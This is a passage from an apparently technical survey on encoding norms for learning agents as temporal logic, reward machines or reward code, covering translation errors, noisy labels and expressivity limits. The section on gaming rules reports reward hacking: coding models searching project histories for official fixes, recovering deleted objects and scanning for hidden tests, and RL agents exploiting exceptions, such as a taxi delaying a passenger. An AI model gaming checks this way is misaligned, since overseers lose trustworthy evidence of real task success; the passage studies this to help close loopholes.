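A longer rule has a condition c₀ with a duty d₀, then an exception c₁ with its own duty d₁, and so on. With two exceptions, it compiles to:

```
c0 & !c1       ->  d0
c0 & c1 & !c2  ->  d1
c0 & c1 & c2   ->  d2
```

Here each exception qualifies the one before it. Troquard and colleagues mention in a footnote that the clauses could instead be grouped so that each exception overrides everything before it. For the original curtain rule, both groupings produce the same duties in every situation. They differ once someone adds the clause about opening the curtains in a fire. That clause has no effect under the first grouping. Under the second, the robot opens the curtains in a fire even if the user is undressed but calm, which is presumably the purpose of the clause.

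The ambiguity was harmless until someone revised the rule. A consistency check wouldn't find it, because both formulas are consistent. A programmer faces the same choice when deciding whether `if fire` belongs in the innermost branch or at the top of the function. Code has a small advantage here, because the indentation shows which option the programmer chose.

Single words can also be hard to translate. In the curtain rule, the user "tells" the robot to open the curtains and the robot "tells" the user why it won't. The first is a request and the second a statement, so they need different symbols, but Troquard and colleagues leave it to the engineer to notice this. The phrase "highly distressed" becomes the single letter h, whose value the robot is supposed to sense. The formula specifies exactly what follows from distress, but not how to recognise it.

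### Numbers missing from the text

Some words need a number before software can apply them. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026), which turns traffic rules into Prolog, describes earlier work by Maierhofer and colleagues on the rules for German interstates. They extracted each rule from the text, made it concrete by giving vague terms precise meanings, defined its predicates, and assembled a formula in a temporal logic with time limits.

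Consider a duty to keep a safe distance. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and the driver behind takes one second to react. If both cars brake equally hard, a gap of 30 metres is enough, because that is how far the second car travels before it starts to brake. If the car in front brakes at 8 m/s² and the one behind manages only 6 m/s², the necessary gap is

30 + 30²/(2 × 6) − 30²/(2 × 8) = 48.75 metres

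A driver who stays 40 metres behind the vehicle ahead complies with the norm under one set of assumptions and violates it under the other, even though the formula `G safe_distance` is the same in both cases. The formula doesn't specify the minimum distance, so people have to set it separately, like the penalty in a reward function, though here they can at least measure braking and reaction times.

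### Language models as translators

Language models can now do much of the translation into formulas. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models each translate 15 requirements from real software documents five times, producing 450 formulas. They judged the formulas by hand because a requirement can have several correct translations. They concluded that general-purpose models, without special training for the task, now perform well enough to assist in partly automated translation.

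An older system they cite, for a related logic, reached 46.4% accuracy after special training, compared with 2% for a general-purpose model. The six models in the new test, which include GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are no longer the strongest available, so current models probably do better. But the test used software requirements, and norms with exceptions and duties that follow a breach may be harder.

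Newcomb and Ochoa also measured the chance that at least one of several attempts is correct. If two of a model's five formulas are correct, one formula drawn at random is correct 40% of the time, while a random set of three contains a correct one 90% of the time. Having several formulas helps only if somebody can pick out the correct one, and people are not very good at reading temporal logic.

Software can't always determine whether a translation is correct either. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) deals with logics that describe what groups of agents can bring about. It counts a translation as correct if the formula exactly matches a reference or if another language model judges that the two mean the same. An equivalence checker wouldn't be enough, because a good translation may use different names. A solver treats `G !eat` and `G !ghost_consumed`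 as unrelated formulas until someone specifies that the two propositions are the same.

Names also matter when several translations are combined. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) splits legal texts into short snippets before translating them. With any such method, if a ban in one snippet uses `ghost` and its exception in another uses `monster` for the same thing, the exception never affects the ban, and the prover doesn't report an error.

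### From images to propositions

In a video game, a reward machine's labelling function can usually read the propositions from the game's internal state. A robot with a camera has no such access, so *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) used a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in words, to identify the propositions. A language model wrote the reward machines from task descriptions.

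Writing the machines was the easier part. The model invented its own propositions and built a machine from them. In 114 of 120 runs, the machine was equivalent to one written by an expert, and in the other six it was malformed. All 120 machines were correct when the researchers supplied the propositions.

Labelling the images was less reliable. In a simple grid world with coloured shapes, 99.6% of the labels were correct. In a scene where a robot arm handles a drawer, a window and a cube, 85.7% were correct, and for the proposition "the window is fully open" only 59% were. The window was fully open in 36.1% of the images, so a labeller that always answered "no" would have been right 63.9% of the time. The wording of the proposition may be part of the difficulty, since the correct answer is "no" even when the window is almost fully open.

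Parac and Ardon then trained agents on 12 tasks, using machines written by experts so that only the labels could be wrong. These are some of the success rates:

| Task | Labels taken as certain | Labels treated as uncertain | Perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the red, green and blue triangles in order | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Open the drawer and the window | 59% | 98% | 98% |
| Close the drawer and the window, then lock both | 16% | 53% | 97% |
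| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 53% | 73% | 72% |
| Pick up the red, green and blue boxes in order | 77% | 74% | 75% |

An agent that treats labels as uncertain keeps a probability for each state of the machine instead of assuming it knows the state. Suppose the task is to reach a red object, and the labeller reports "red" but no shape. Every object in the grid world has both a colour and a shape, so the report is probably a mistake. In Parac and Ardon's worked example, the agent remains 94% sure it hasn't reached a red object. If the labeller reports both "red" and "circle", the agent becomes 84% sure it has.

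The locking task shows how much labels can matter, but they weren't the only problem. A different learning algorithm reached 92% with the same model's labels. The experiments also offer some support for breaking tasks into propositions. When the vision-language model had to judge from the whole command whether the agent had visited the three triangles in order, the trained agents succeeded 14% of the time. Asking it small questions about single images worked far better. But a Python program with a variable for the current stage could ask the same questions.

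### How a 5% error grows

Labelling errors are worse for norms that depend on the past. Take the two-state machine for the ban that lapses once Pac-Man has eaten a ghost. Suppose that Pac-Man eats no ghosts, but 5% of the labels are wrong, independently of one another. A single false "eat" ends the ban, so the chance that the machine is still in the correct state after n moves is 0.95ⁿ:

| Moves | Machine still correct |
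|---|---|
| 10 | 60% |
| 14 | 49% |
| 50 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.6% |

The first false label costs Pac-Man 1000 points for a ghost he never touched. After that, he can eat real ghosts without any penalty.

Enforcing a permanent ban requires no memory that errors could corrupt, but false penalties still add up. With the penalty of 1637 points from the restraining-bolt experiments, Pac-Man would lose an average of 5 × 1637 = 8185 points to false penalties over 100 innocent moves. Clearing the maze without eating a ghost earned at most 995 points there. Pac-Man would therefore score higher by getting eaten as early as possible, even though the formula and the penalty are both what the designer intended.

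Parac and Ardon measured this kind of growth by flipping correct labels at random in the grid world. The agent had to visit six objects, first the red ones, then the blue, then the green. Flipping 0.5% of the labels put the machine in a wrong state in 15% of episodes, flipping 2% did so in 46%, and flipping 5% in 75%. Many errors did no damage because the flipped proposition was irrelevant in the machine's current state. At 5%, agents that treated the labels as certain succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 52% for those that tracked probabilities. But tracking probabilities requires an estimate of the error rate, and when that estimate was twice the true rate, success fell to zero.

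### Rare events and false alarms

Even a very accurate detector can be misleading about rare events. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent looking for coffee on a map of 108 cells, two of which have a coffee machine. Its sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not the cell has a machine. Out of 10,800 readings spread evenly over the map, 200 are at a coffee machine and produce 198 correct detections. The other 10,600 produce 106 false ones. When the sensor detects coffee, it is therefore right only 198 times out of 304, or 65%.

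Well-trained agents rarely violate their rules. The best vegan agents broke the ban less than once in a hundred games. If a game lasts 100 moves, a detector with 99% accuracy would raise about one false alarm per game, so more than 99% of the violations it logged would be false alarms.

Repeated readings don't necessarily make the agent's beliefs more accurate. If the agent walks into a wall and stays where it is, its sensor may repeat the same mistake. The usual calculation treats each reading as new evidence, so the agent's confidence that it has found coffee rises from 65% to 88% and then 96%, although it has learned nothing new.

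Parac and colleagues also found that a correct specification isn't always the best one to train on. In a test where all three relevant sensors were unreliable, agents did worse with a perfect handwritten reward machine than with one that software had learned from noisy data. A person who compared the two machines with the task description would therefore have chosen the worse one for training. With the handwritten machine, small probabilities that the task was finished built up at every step until the episode ended too early. They built up more slowly with the learned machine.

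### Plain-language propositions for language models

Norms for chatbots use words that are hard to define in code, such as "judgmental". *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that OpenAI developed to deal with this problem. Earlier methods gave an AI model general guidelines, such as choosing the less harmful response, and left it to decide what counts as harmful. Human annotators also had to fill gaps in their instructions. For messages about self-harm, some preferred answers with a US hotline number, which would not help people in other countries.

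The method splits a policy into propositions that are true or false of a single answer, for example "contains a short apology", "expresses inability to comply" and "contains judgmental language". It then works as follows:

1. A language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each proposition is true.
2. Written rules rank combinations of propositions. When the chatbot should refuse, a polite refusal ranks above a judgmental one, and both rank above an answer that complies.
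3. Software generates sample answers whose ranking is known and uses them to find a weight for each feature.
4. During training, the chatbot's reward is R + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …, where R measures helpfulness, each φ is a feature such as a grader's probability, and each w is its weight.

As with the ordered restraining bolt, people write the ranking and software computes the numbers. On a combined measure of safety and usefulness, the resulting model scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human feedback about safety and 95.8 for one trained on helpfulness alone.

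The grader is the labelling function here, and its accuracy depended heavily on its size. On answers the researchers had labelled themselves, the smallest model judged 43.8% of the propositions correctly and the largest 93.6%. If errors are independent, even the largest would judge five propositions without a mistake only about 72% of the time (0.936⁵). Parac and Ardon's 2026 system similarly uses a model to judge simple propositions and explicit rules to combine them. It adds an automaton to keep track of earlier events.

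This approach lets rules use many more terms, but it makes their definitions harder to inspect. A reader can check the definition of "in range" in three lines of Python, but can only test how the grader applies "judgmental" by trying examples, because that definition is spread over a neural network. Although the written rules are still easy to read, readers can learn less from them about what the system will reward.

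### Meaning in code

Writing the norm in Python avoids translating it into a formula, but still requires interpreting the text and labelling the observations. Parac and Ardon mention a system in which a language model writes the labelling function as code. The system relies on the environment's source code, so it doesn't suit a robot that has only a camera.

Interpreting a statute poses the same problem whether the result is written as logic or as procedural code. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) explains that researchers have used language models to translate laws into both Prolog and Python. One of its cases concerns South Korea's definition of small and medium-sized companies, whose ceilings changed in 2025. An encoding based only on the text in force would apply the new ceilings to the period in which they took effect, but none of the 44 companies between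 the old and new ceilings changed status in the reports for fiscal year 2025. This mistake is equally easy to make in Prolog and Python, and comparing the programs' answers with official records can reveal it, while a proof that the two programs agree would not.

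## When agents keep the rule and defeat its purpose

A norm can fail even when its formula, labels and penalty are exactly what the designer intended. A learning agent looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward, and sometimes that behaviour obeys the wording of a norm while defeating its purpose. *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) calls this norm avoidance. People do it too. In a 2026 thesis, Alcaraz gives the example of the COVID-19 lockdowns, when dog adoptions rose partly because dog owners could still go out for walks.

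Logical rules would have a further advantage over reward code if agents found them harder to game. No published experiment appears to have compared the two directly, but the ways agents game rules are clear enough to show where the choice between logic and code matters.

### Waiting around to collect rewards

The original restraining bolt rewards an agent whenever a formula is true, so the agent can gain reward by idling. Neufeld and colleagues (2024) work through a case where no size of reward produces the right behaviour.

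The merchant starts in a dangerous area, with a rock and a tree further along the road. Extracting ore or wood earns 50 points, and delivering an item to the market earns another 100. The norm forbids taking wood, and the merchant receives r points for every step that doesn't break it. The discount factor is 0.9. The merchant could follow any of these policies:

- The honest merchant fights off the bandits, takes only the ore and sells it.
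- The thief also takes the wood, and loses r points for a single step.
- The idler stays among the bandits, trying and failing to escape, until the game ends after 15 attempts with a penalty of 50 points.

Honesty is better for the merchant than theft only if r exceeds the value of the wood. The merchant sells the wood six steps after taking it, so r must be more than 50 + 100 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 103.1.

The idler's game lasts five steps longer than the honest merchant's, and those steps are worth 1.43r after discounting. The honest merchant earns 75.4 points from the ore and avoids a final penalty worth 10.3, a total advantage of 85.7. The honest merchant therefore outscores the idler only if r is less than 85.7 ÷ 1.43, or about 60. But r must also be above 103, so no value of r works. In their experiments, Neufeld and colleagues saw agents get stuck in cycles for this reason.

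A smaller discount factor would help. With a factor of 0.5, any r between 52 and 6,000 would work. But a sale ten steps away would then be worth only 0.1 points to the merchant, who would have little reason to go to the market.

The idler gets credit for obeying a norm that doesn't yet apply, as does the merchant who never meets a bandit. Code that adds r points unless the merchant is taking wood has the same flaw, but most programmers would probably penalize taking wood instead.

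Violation formulas provide the same remedy in logic, but not all methods use them. Neufeld and colleagues (2026) point out that a 2024 method by Xiao, Li and Wang for training neural networks on temporal formulas still rewards compliance, so its agents may also procrastinate.

### Preventing a duty from arising

Penalties remove the payment for idling, but an agent can still keep a conditional duty by making sure the condition never occurs. Suppose a care robot must reach a patient within two minutes of hearing a bell. The violation formula could be

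`F(bell & (!at_patient U time_up))`

This formula never becomes true for a robot that moves the bell out of the patient's reach, or for one so attentive that the patient never needs to ring. Neither the formula nor a Python function that starts a timer when the bell rings can distinguish between the two robots, because the bell never rings in either case.

Designers can look for such cases by counting how often the rule's condition occurs. If the patient rang 20 times a day before the robot's training and never afterwards, the designers should find out why. The condition is easy to extract automatically from a formula, and programmers can get a similar count for code from a coverage tool, which records how often each branch runs. Designers can't tell from either count whether the silence is good or bad. To judge that, they need another norm, perhaps one requiring the bell to stay within reach.

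### A ban that lapses after the first breach

An agent can also bring about an exception on purpose. The 2022 experiments with the normative supervisor, which filters out forbidden moves, included a ban on eating ghosts that lapses for the rest of the game once Pac-Man has broken it:

```
vegan:  ghost(G)  ⇒  must not eat(G)
lapse:  violated  ⇝  eat(G)
```

The supervisor lets Pac-Man break the ban only when every available move could lead to eating a ghost, so he has to get into such a position before he can use the exception. After that he may eat up to three more ghosts.

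The researchers also tried a narrower exception, which allowed Pac-Man to eat only another ghost of the same colour. These are the results for 1,000 games with each version:

| Norm | Breaches | Ghosts eaten | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban without exceptions | about 43 | 43 | 90.7% |
| Ban lapses after a breach | 55 | 97 | 91.4% |
| Ban lapses for one colour | 57 | 68 | 90.6% |

The researchers thought breaches had risen because the exception changed what Pac-Man learned. Under the plain ban, he ate ghosts so rarely that the points hardly affected his Q-values. Once a breach made more ghosts available, the extra points had a larger effect and drew him into more positions where he couldn't avoid eating one. The researchers suggested withholding rewards for anything that results from a violation.

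This explanation is plausible, but the numbers don't establish it. Of the 97 ghosts, 42 were legal, so most of the increase came from Pac-Man using the exception as written. Only a rise in breaches would suggest that he sought out the exception, and breaches rose from about 43 to 55. Counts of rare events typically vary by about their square root, here roughly 7, so a difference of 12 could easily be chance. The 57 breaches in the other version make a real effect somewhat more likely but don't confirm it.

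Some exceptions to a rule don't depend on any condition that the agent could bring about. For example, the vegetarian Pac-Man may eat the blue ghost at any time, whatever he has done before.

### A taxi that waits for the evening

In a clearer case from Alcaraz's experiments, a simulated taxi had to pick up a passenger and drive to a building without exceeding the speed limit. The rules made an exception for late taxis, and a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counted as late.

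In one version of the game, waiting without a passenger carried no penalty. With a passenger on board, each slow step lost the taxi 1 point and each fast step half a point. The taxi learned to wait until evening before collecting the passenger, then drove fast. It scored 140.5 points with no violations, which fits 45 points for the pickup and 100 for the delivery, minus nine fast steps. The same trip at the legal speed would have scored 136, so making the passenger wait gained the taxi 4.5 points.

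Another version had the same rules but penalized every step, including those without a passenger. Alcaraz reports no such delay in that version. Someone who read only the rules couldn't have told which taxi would wait, because the difference was in the reward.

### Who caused the exception?

To detect this behaviour, Alcaraz distinguishes violating a norm from failing to comply with it. A tram that speeds fails to comply with the speed limit, but if an exception for late trams has defeated the limit, speeding isn't a violation. With C = −1 for non-compliance, D = −1 for a defeated norm and 0 otherwise, the violation signal is

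V = min(0, C − D)

A tram that speeds while on time gets −1 − 0 = −1. A late one gets −1 − (−1) = 0, so ordinary training has no objection to it. The definition of norm avoidance covers this second case, where an agent does what a defeated norm would have forbidden. Alcaraz recognises two excuses:

- Something outside the agent defeated the norm, and no route to the agent's goal complies with it.
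- The agent defeated the norm on a fully compliant path to one of its goals, and every compliant path would have done the same.

As printed, the definition requires both excuses. Under it, a car that drives on the pavement because an obstacle blocks its only road would be at fault, but Alcaraz treats that behaviour as correct. The test results make sense only if one excuse is enough.

The first excuse depends on whether the agent is responsible for the norm's defeat. The agent learns a Q-function, Q_D, that estimates how likely each action is to lead to that defeat, written as a negative number. An agent is responsible if it chose an action when another had a higher Q_D. Suppose the norm is defeated when a tram is late. A tram that leaves on time has a 10% chance of becoming late, and one that waits for more passengers is certain to be late. The values are −0.1 and −1, so a tram that waits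 is responsible for the defeat. If a landslide has blocked the line, both values are −1 and the tram isn't responsible.

Under this test, even a difference of 0.001 makes the agent responsible, and values learned by trial and error can differ that much by accident. Alcaraz suggests allowing a tolerance in environments that involve chance.

Three strategies use this test. Each ranks the agent's objectives strictly:

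- **Lex** first minimises violations, then non-compliance under exceptions the agent caused, and finally maximises reward.
- **Lex-C** adds two objectives before reward, reaching goals and then minimising all other non-compliance, so the agent prefers a compliant route if one exists.
- **Lex-O** uses the same order as Lex-C but forgives an exception that the agent caused on the best route to a goal, if it could have reached that goal in full compliance.

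Alcaraz compared them with a policy that only maximises reward, in six small environments without randomness:

| Situation | Desired behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obstacle blocks a car's only road | Use the pavement | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| An obstacle blocks the road, but there is a detour | Take the detour | – | – | ✓ | ✓ |
| An electricity user may buy from the national grid only after using less than its ideal share of a common pool | Use the full share and buy nothing | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
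| The user can also take less in order to share with neighbours | Share, then buy | – | – | – | ✓ |
| A tram may speed only when late | Leave on time | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| The tram can also wait to serve a busy stop | Wait, then shorten the next stop | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

The reward-only policy gets one of the six cases right, Lex gets four, Lex-C five and Lex-O all six. Lex-C and Lex-O differ only on the fourth case, which depends on a moral judgement about whether a user who was generous may also profit from the exception. Alcaraz acknowledges that people who disagree with that judgement may prefer Lex-C.

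The comparison also lacks an important baseline, an agent that minimises violations and then maximises reward. Such an agent would have more reason to look for exceptions than the reward-only policy, which breaks the norm in three of the cases. Lex-C and Lex-O need a designer to label the agent's goals, and none of the strategies covers two agents that trigger exceptions for each other.

### How agents game tests and reward code

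Coded rewards have a similar problem, usually called reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what the designer wanted. Alcaraz distinguishes norm avoidance from reward hacking because a norm-avoiding agent does complete its task, though in an unwanted way. In both cases, however, the agent exploits a gap between what someone wrote and what they meant.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measures this for language models that use software tools. The share of attempts with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. To succeed, some models tried to change a task's constraints, a blunter method than triggering an exception. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V3, a related model without R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, had a rate of only 0.6%. It also warns against combining different kinds of reward hacking into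 one rate, so it would make little sense to compare these percentages with Pac-Man's 55 breaches.

Newer coding models still look for shortcuts. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that nearly every model tested tried to obtain the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. The models searched a project's history for the official fix, recovered deleted objects from its version-control storage, and scanned the file system for hidden tests.

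Writing the goal in logic would not have closed these loopholes. The formula `F tests_pass` becomes true however the agent gets the tests to pass, and a Python grader has the same weakness. The taxi's exception would be as easy to exploit in logic as it is when written as the condition `if fast and not late` in a reward function.

Clearer requirements may help more than a different notation. *EvilGenie* (2025) found far more reward hacking on ambiguous programming problems than on unambiguous ones, in all three coding agents it compared. This may be partly because an honest solution is less likely to pass when the problem doesn't specify what the tests check.

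### Finding and closing loopholes

Rules with explicit exceptions have a modest advantage. Software can list every defeater and every rule that overrides another, and the designer can then check whether the agent could bring about each one's condition and what it would gain. In a long reward function, an exception may be easy to miss, such as a `not late` in the middle of an `if` statement. But the list alone doesn't show what the agent would gain, since the taxi's gain depended on how much it lost by waiting. The list also includes only exceptions written as such, and a change to a definition elsewhere can have the same effect.

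The notation makes no difference to an agent like Pac-Man, which never sees the rules and finds loopholes by trial and error. But a language model that receives its policy as text could use a clear list of exceptions to find a loophole, just as the designer can.

Compiling exceptions into rewards can create new loopholes. In the 2024 version of the restraining bolt, Neufeld and colleagues gave the merchant a penalty of 100 points for cutting wood, and a permission that gave the 100 points back if the merchant had no wood yet. The permission's formula was `F(extract & at_tree & !has_wood)`. Without `at_tree`, the merchant would have earned 100 points for mining a rock while carrying no wood. A programmer who instead adds `and has_wood` to the penalty's condition can't make this mistake, because that code never gives points back.

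Once someone has found a loophole, a rule is easy to patch. Suppose the tram's operator wants to stop it from making itself late:

```
limit:    moving                  ⇒  must not speed
delay:    late                    ⇝  speed
dawdle:   late, waited_by_choice  ⇒  must not speed
dawdle > delay
```

This closes the loophole, but now a tram that waited for a passenger in a wheelchair can't catch up either. The operator adds another exception:

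```
assist:   helped_passenger        ⇝  speed
```

Nothing overrides `assist`, so a tram that has helped someone is allowed to speed again. If extra passengers still bring extra reward, the tram can increase its reward by finding somebody to help at every stop. The operator can name and repair this loophole too, but each repair that contains an exception adds another condition the agent can bring about to get around the rule.

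Developers who grade coding agents with tests also add one patch after another. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model's developers evaluated submissions in a separate environment, removed later changes from the project histories, and had another model look for cheating in solutions that passed. The first two patches remove opportunities to cheat without adding exceptions, while the third adds a judge that an agent might learn to fool.

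The tram's operator could likewise remove the opportunity by no longer rewarding the tram for passengers who board after the scheduled departure. The tram would then gain nothing by waiting for them, and the exception for late trams could stay unchanged.

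## What logical rules cannot express

The tram's operator could write each repair as a rule, but some norms have no such rule because the chosen language cannot express them.

The expressivity of a language is what people can state in it. Researchers who compare languages for goals and norms use the word in two senses. The first is which sets of histories the language can describe, such as the set of all games in which Pac-Man eats no ghosts. The second is which rankings of policies its objectives can produce. A language can be strong in one sense and weak in the other.

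### Every other hour

Suppose a care robot has to check on a patient every other hour, starting now, and may make extra checks whenever it likes. An automaton for this norm needs two states, "even" and "odd", which alternate every hour, and a third for a missed check. In Python, one condition is enough:

```
if hour % 2 == 0 and not check:
    points -= r
```

No LTL formula expresses this norm. An obvious attempt, `check & G(check -> X X check)`, requires a check now and another two hours after every check, so a single extra check at hour 3 would make checks mandatory at hours 5, 7, 9 and so on. Adding a requirement that the robot skip every odd hour would forbid the extra checks.

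Comparing two robots that each skip only one hourly check shows why every attempt fails. The robot that skips hour 100 breaks the norm, and the one that skips hour 101 keeps it. Any formula with fewer than 100 uses of X ("next") has the same truth value for both. Without temporal operators, a formula depends only on the first hour, when both robots check. Each X moves the evaluation one hour later, so fewer than 100 of them can't reach the skipped hour. "Until" can reach any later hour, but `p U q` only means that q is true now, or that p is true now and `p U q` is true an hour later, so adding one more ordinary hour before the skipped one doesn't change the result. A formula with 100 uses of X could distinguish these two robots, but not robots that skip hours 200 and 201.

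*Positional Properties in Temporal Logic* (2026) gives the general result that LTL expresses exactly the "star-free" sets of infinite histories, which rules out this kind of counting. Star-free expressions are like regular expressions but lack the star, the operator for repeating something any number of times (*Languages recognised by finite semigroups*, 2020). *A first-order logic characterization of safety and co-safety languages* (2022) gives the same equivalence for finite histories, so LTLf has the same limit. The textbook example of this limit is the set of sequences with an even number of a's, for which *MLRegTest* (2023) shows a small automaton.

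Designers can get around the problem by adding a proposition, `even_hour`, and writing `G(even_hour -> check)`. The labelling function then does the counting in ordinary code. This is easy for a clock, but a proof about the formula doesn't cover the part of the norm that the logic couldn't express.

### Debts of any size

Automata have their own limit. Suppose a household may borrow units of electricity from a common store and must return all of them by the end of the month. The code needs one variable:

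```
if borrowed:
    owed += 1
if returned:
    owed -= 1
if month_over and owed > 0:
    points -= r
```

An automaton with ten states can't track a household's debt if the household can owe anything from 0 to 10 units. There are eleven possible debts, so at least two of them, for example 3 and 7, must leave the automaton in the same state. If the household then returns three units and the month ends, the automaton gives the same verdict for both debts, although a household that owed 7 still owes four units. An automaton with more states fails in the same way once debts can be larger. LTL can't express the norm either, because every LTL formula translates into a finite automaton.

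If nobody may borrow more than 50 units, a finite automaton can track debt with one state for each possible amount. The restriction to finitely many states therefore matters mainly when the designer doesn't know the largest number in advance, or when a state for every number would make the automaton unreadable.

Several research groups have given reward machines more memory. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a stack, so each loan could put a token on top and each repayment could take one off. It also describes earlier machines with counters. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, go further and use a specification language, RML, that can store numbers and text. This is their specification for any number of a's followed by the same number of b's, with the "or" sign spelled out:

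```
Main = A<1>;
A<n> = a (A<n+1> or B<n-1>);
B<n> = if (n > 0) b B<n-1> else b;
```

After two a's, for example, the specification can move to `B<1>`, which requires two b's.

In Donnelly and colleagues' main experiment, an agent on a grid received a number N from 1 to 10, then had to visit square B, square C and finally square D N times. They compared RML with machines that use counters, which they had built to recognise numbers only up to 3, an arbitrary cut-off. The RML agents learned the task for all ten numbers, while the counter machines failed above 3. Up to 3, however, the fastest learner was a counter machine that updated many of its states after each step, much as QRM does.

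With the extra memory, an RML monitor can have infinitely many states, in which case ordinary tabular Q-learning is no longer guaranteed to converge. Donnelly and colleagues avoided this in their experiments by keeping N small. They also leave open which questions about RML specifications an algorithm can decide.

RML is also close to a programming language because it has variables, conditions and recursive definitions, so its users can make the same mistakes as programmers. In another task, the agent should visit C if it has seen fewer than three A's and D otherwise, but the published specification swaps the two branches.

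### Seventeen ways to rank policies

So far, code can do everything that the logics and automata can, but the comparison is less simple for rankings of policies. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of specifying an objective, covering all 289 ordered pairs. They say that one formalism can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can.

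Three of the 17 formalisms matter most here. An LTL formula ranks policies by the probability that they make it true, a reward machine by their expected discounted reward, and limit-average reward by their average reward per step in the long run. Each can produce a ranking that neither of the others can.

One of the proofs works as follows. Imagine an endless game in which, at every step, Pac-Man eats a ghost with probability p. The table compares the formula `G !eat` with a penalty of 1000 points for the first ghost, at a discount factor of 0.9:

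| p | Probability that `G !eat` is true | Expected discounted penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 92 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 909 |

In an endless game, a policy with even a tiny probability p of eating a ghost at each step is certain to eat one eventually. The formula therefore ranks the policy that never eats ghosts first and ranks all the others equally below it.

No reward machine can produce this ranking, whatever its rewards. As p shrinks, the first ghost comes later and discounting reduces its effect towards zero, so the policy's value approaches the value of never eating. If all policies with p above 0 had the same value, that value would have to equal the value of never eating, and all the policies would rank equally.

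That doesn't make the formula's ranking better. Few people would consider a Pac-Man that eats one ghost in ten thousand steps as bad as one that eats one at the first opportunity, and the discounted penalty at least distinguishes between them.

Suppose that nothing in the game is random and that three policies lead Pac-Man to eat no ghosts, one ghost and two ghosts. Each policy produces a single history, and a formula is either true or false of it, so at least two of the three policies must share a rank. A reward machine can rank all three differently by subtracting 1000 points per ghost. Limit-average reward also fails to separate them, because if Pac-Man eats both ghosts early and then plays on forever, the average penalty per step falls towards zero.

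Subramani and colleagues consider only policies that choose an action based on the current state, as in Q-learning. Their impossibility results still hold when policies may also depend on the past, but some of their positive results don't.

### Treating two patients alike

A reward that depends only on the latest move does worse than LTL or a reward machine on some simple norms. Suppose a robot sees two patients in turn and can give each a red or a blue pill. The pills are equally good, but the robot must treat both patients the same.

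A Markovian reward gives each patient's pill its own score, and the policy's value is the sum of these scores. For the second patient, the norm requires red to score higher than blue if the first patient got red, and blue to score higher than red if the first patient got blue. The second patient's scores don't depend on the first patient's pill, so they can't meet both requirements. Subramani and colleagues prove an equivalent case, adapting earlier work by Abel and colleagues.

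In LTL, the norm is `G red | G blue`, where the bar means "or". A reward machine or a Python program with a variable can record the last pill, so temporal formulas have an advantage here over the simplest reward functions, but not over code in general.

### Are reward machines weaker than LTL?

Shao describes reward machines as "strictly weaker than LTL", which seems to contradict the comparison of the 17 formalisms. Most of the disagreement arises because Shao is writing about which histories a formalism can describe, while the comparison is about how it can rank policies. The LTL formula `F G !eat` means that from some point on, Pac-Man never eats another ghost. No finite part of a game can show whether this is true, and Shao points out that reward machines can't express properties of infinite sequences. They can still rank three policies that LTL can't rank.

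Even for histories, "strictly" is too strong. Shao also equates reward machines with regular expressions, which can describe a check every other hour. A reward machine can therefore penalise a robot for missing one of these checks, but no LTL formula can distinguish histories with a missed check from those without one.

LTL's advantage with infinite histories is also smaller than it seems for norms, because a breach that doesn't show at any particular step can't trigger a penalty or be proved in court.

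### Acceptable risk

Some rankings are out of reach even for a reward function that can run any program on the complete history. Suppose an authority accepts a collision risk of up to one in a million per trip and doesn't care about reductions below that. To keep things simple, suppose also that a trip has only two possible histories, with scores u for a safe trip and v for a collision. A policy with collision risk p then has the expected score

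(1 − p)u + pv

The authority is indifferent between a crash risk of zero and one of one in a million, so both must have the same expected score. That requires u = v, but then a policy that crashes on half of its trips also gets the same score.

The threshold applies to a probability, which is a property of the policy and not of any single trip. A designer therefore has to state it outside the score, as Makarova and Abbas do in their formulas. A logic can express such a threshold, unlike any reward function, although a program that computes the policy's risk could also check it.

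People who favour rewards can reply that such a ranking isn't rational. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms ranks the gambles by the expected value of some score. The threshold ranking must therefore violate at least one axiom, and Subramani and colleagues leave open whether that counts against the ranking or the axioms. Regulators do set limits of this form, but they may do so because limits are easy to enforce, not because they are indifferent to risks below the limit.

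### Degrees of harm

The formula `F harm` is true whether the robot spills some water on a patient or breaks the patient's arm. Restraining bolts address this by giving each kind of harm its own violation formula and penalty. That works for a few distinct kinds of harm but not for a quantity, such as how close a robot comes to someone while carrying hot soup.

Numerical temporal logics replace true and false with numbers. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) gives every LTLf formula a value from 0 to 1. "Not p" has the value 1 − p, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. `G` takes the smallest value over time and `F` takes the largest. Software compiles the formula into a monitor that keeps these running values in registers and uses them to calculate the reward.

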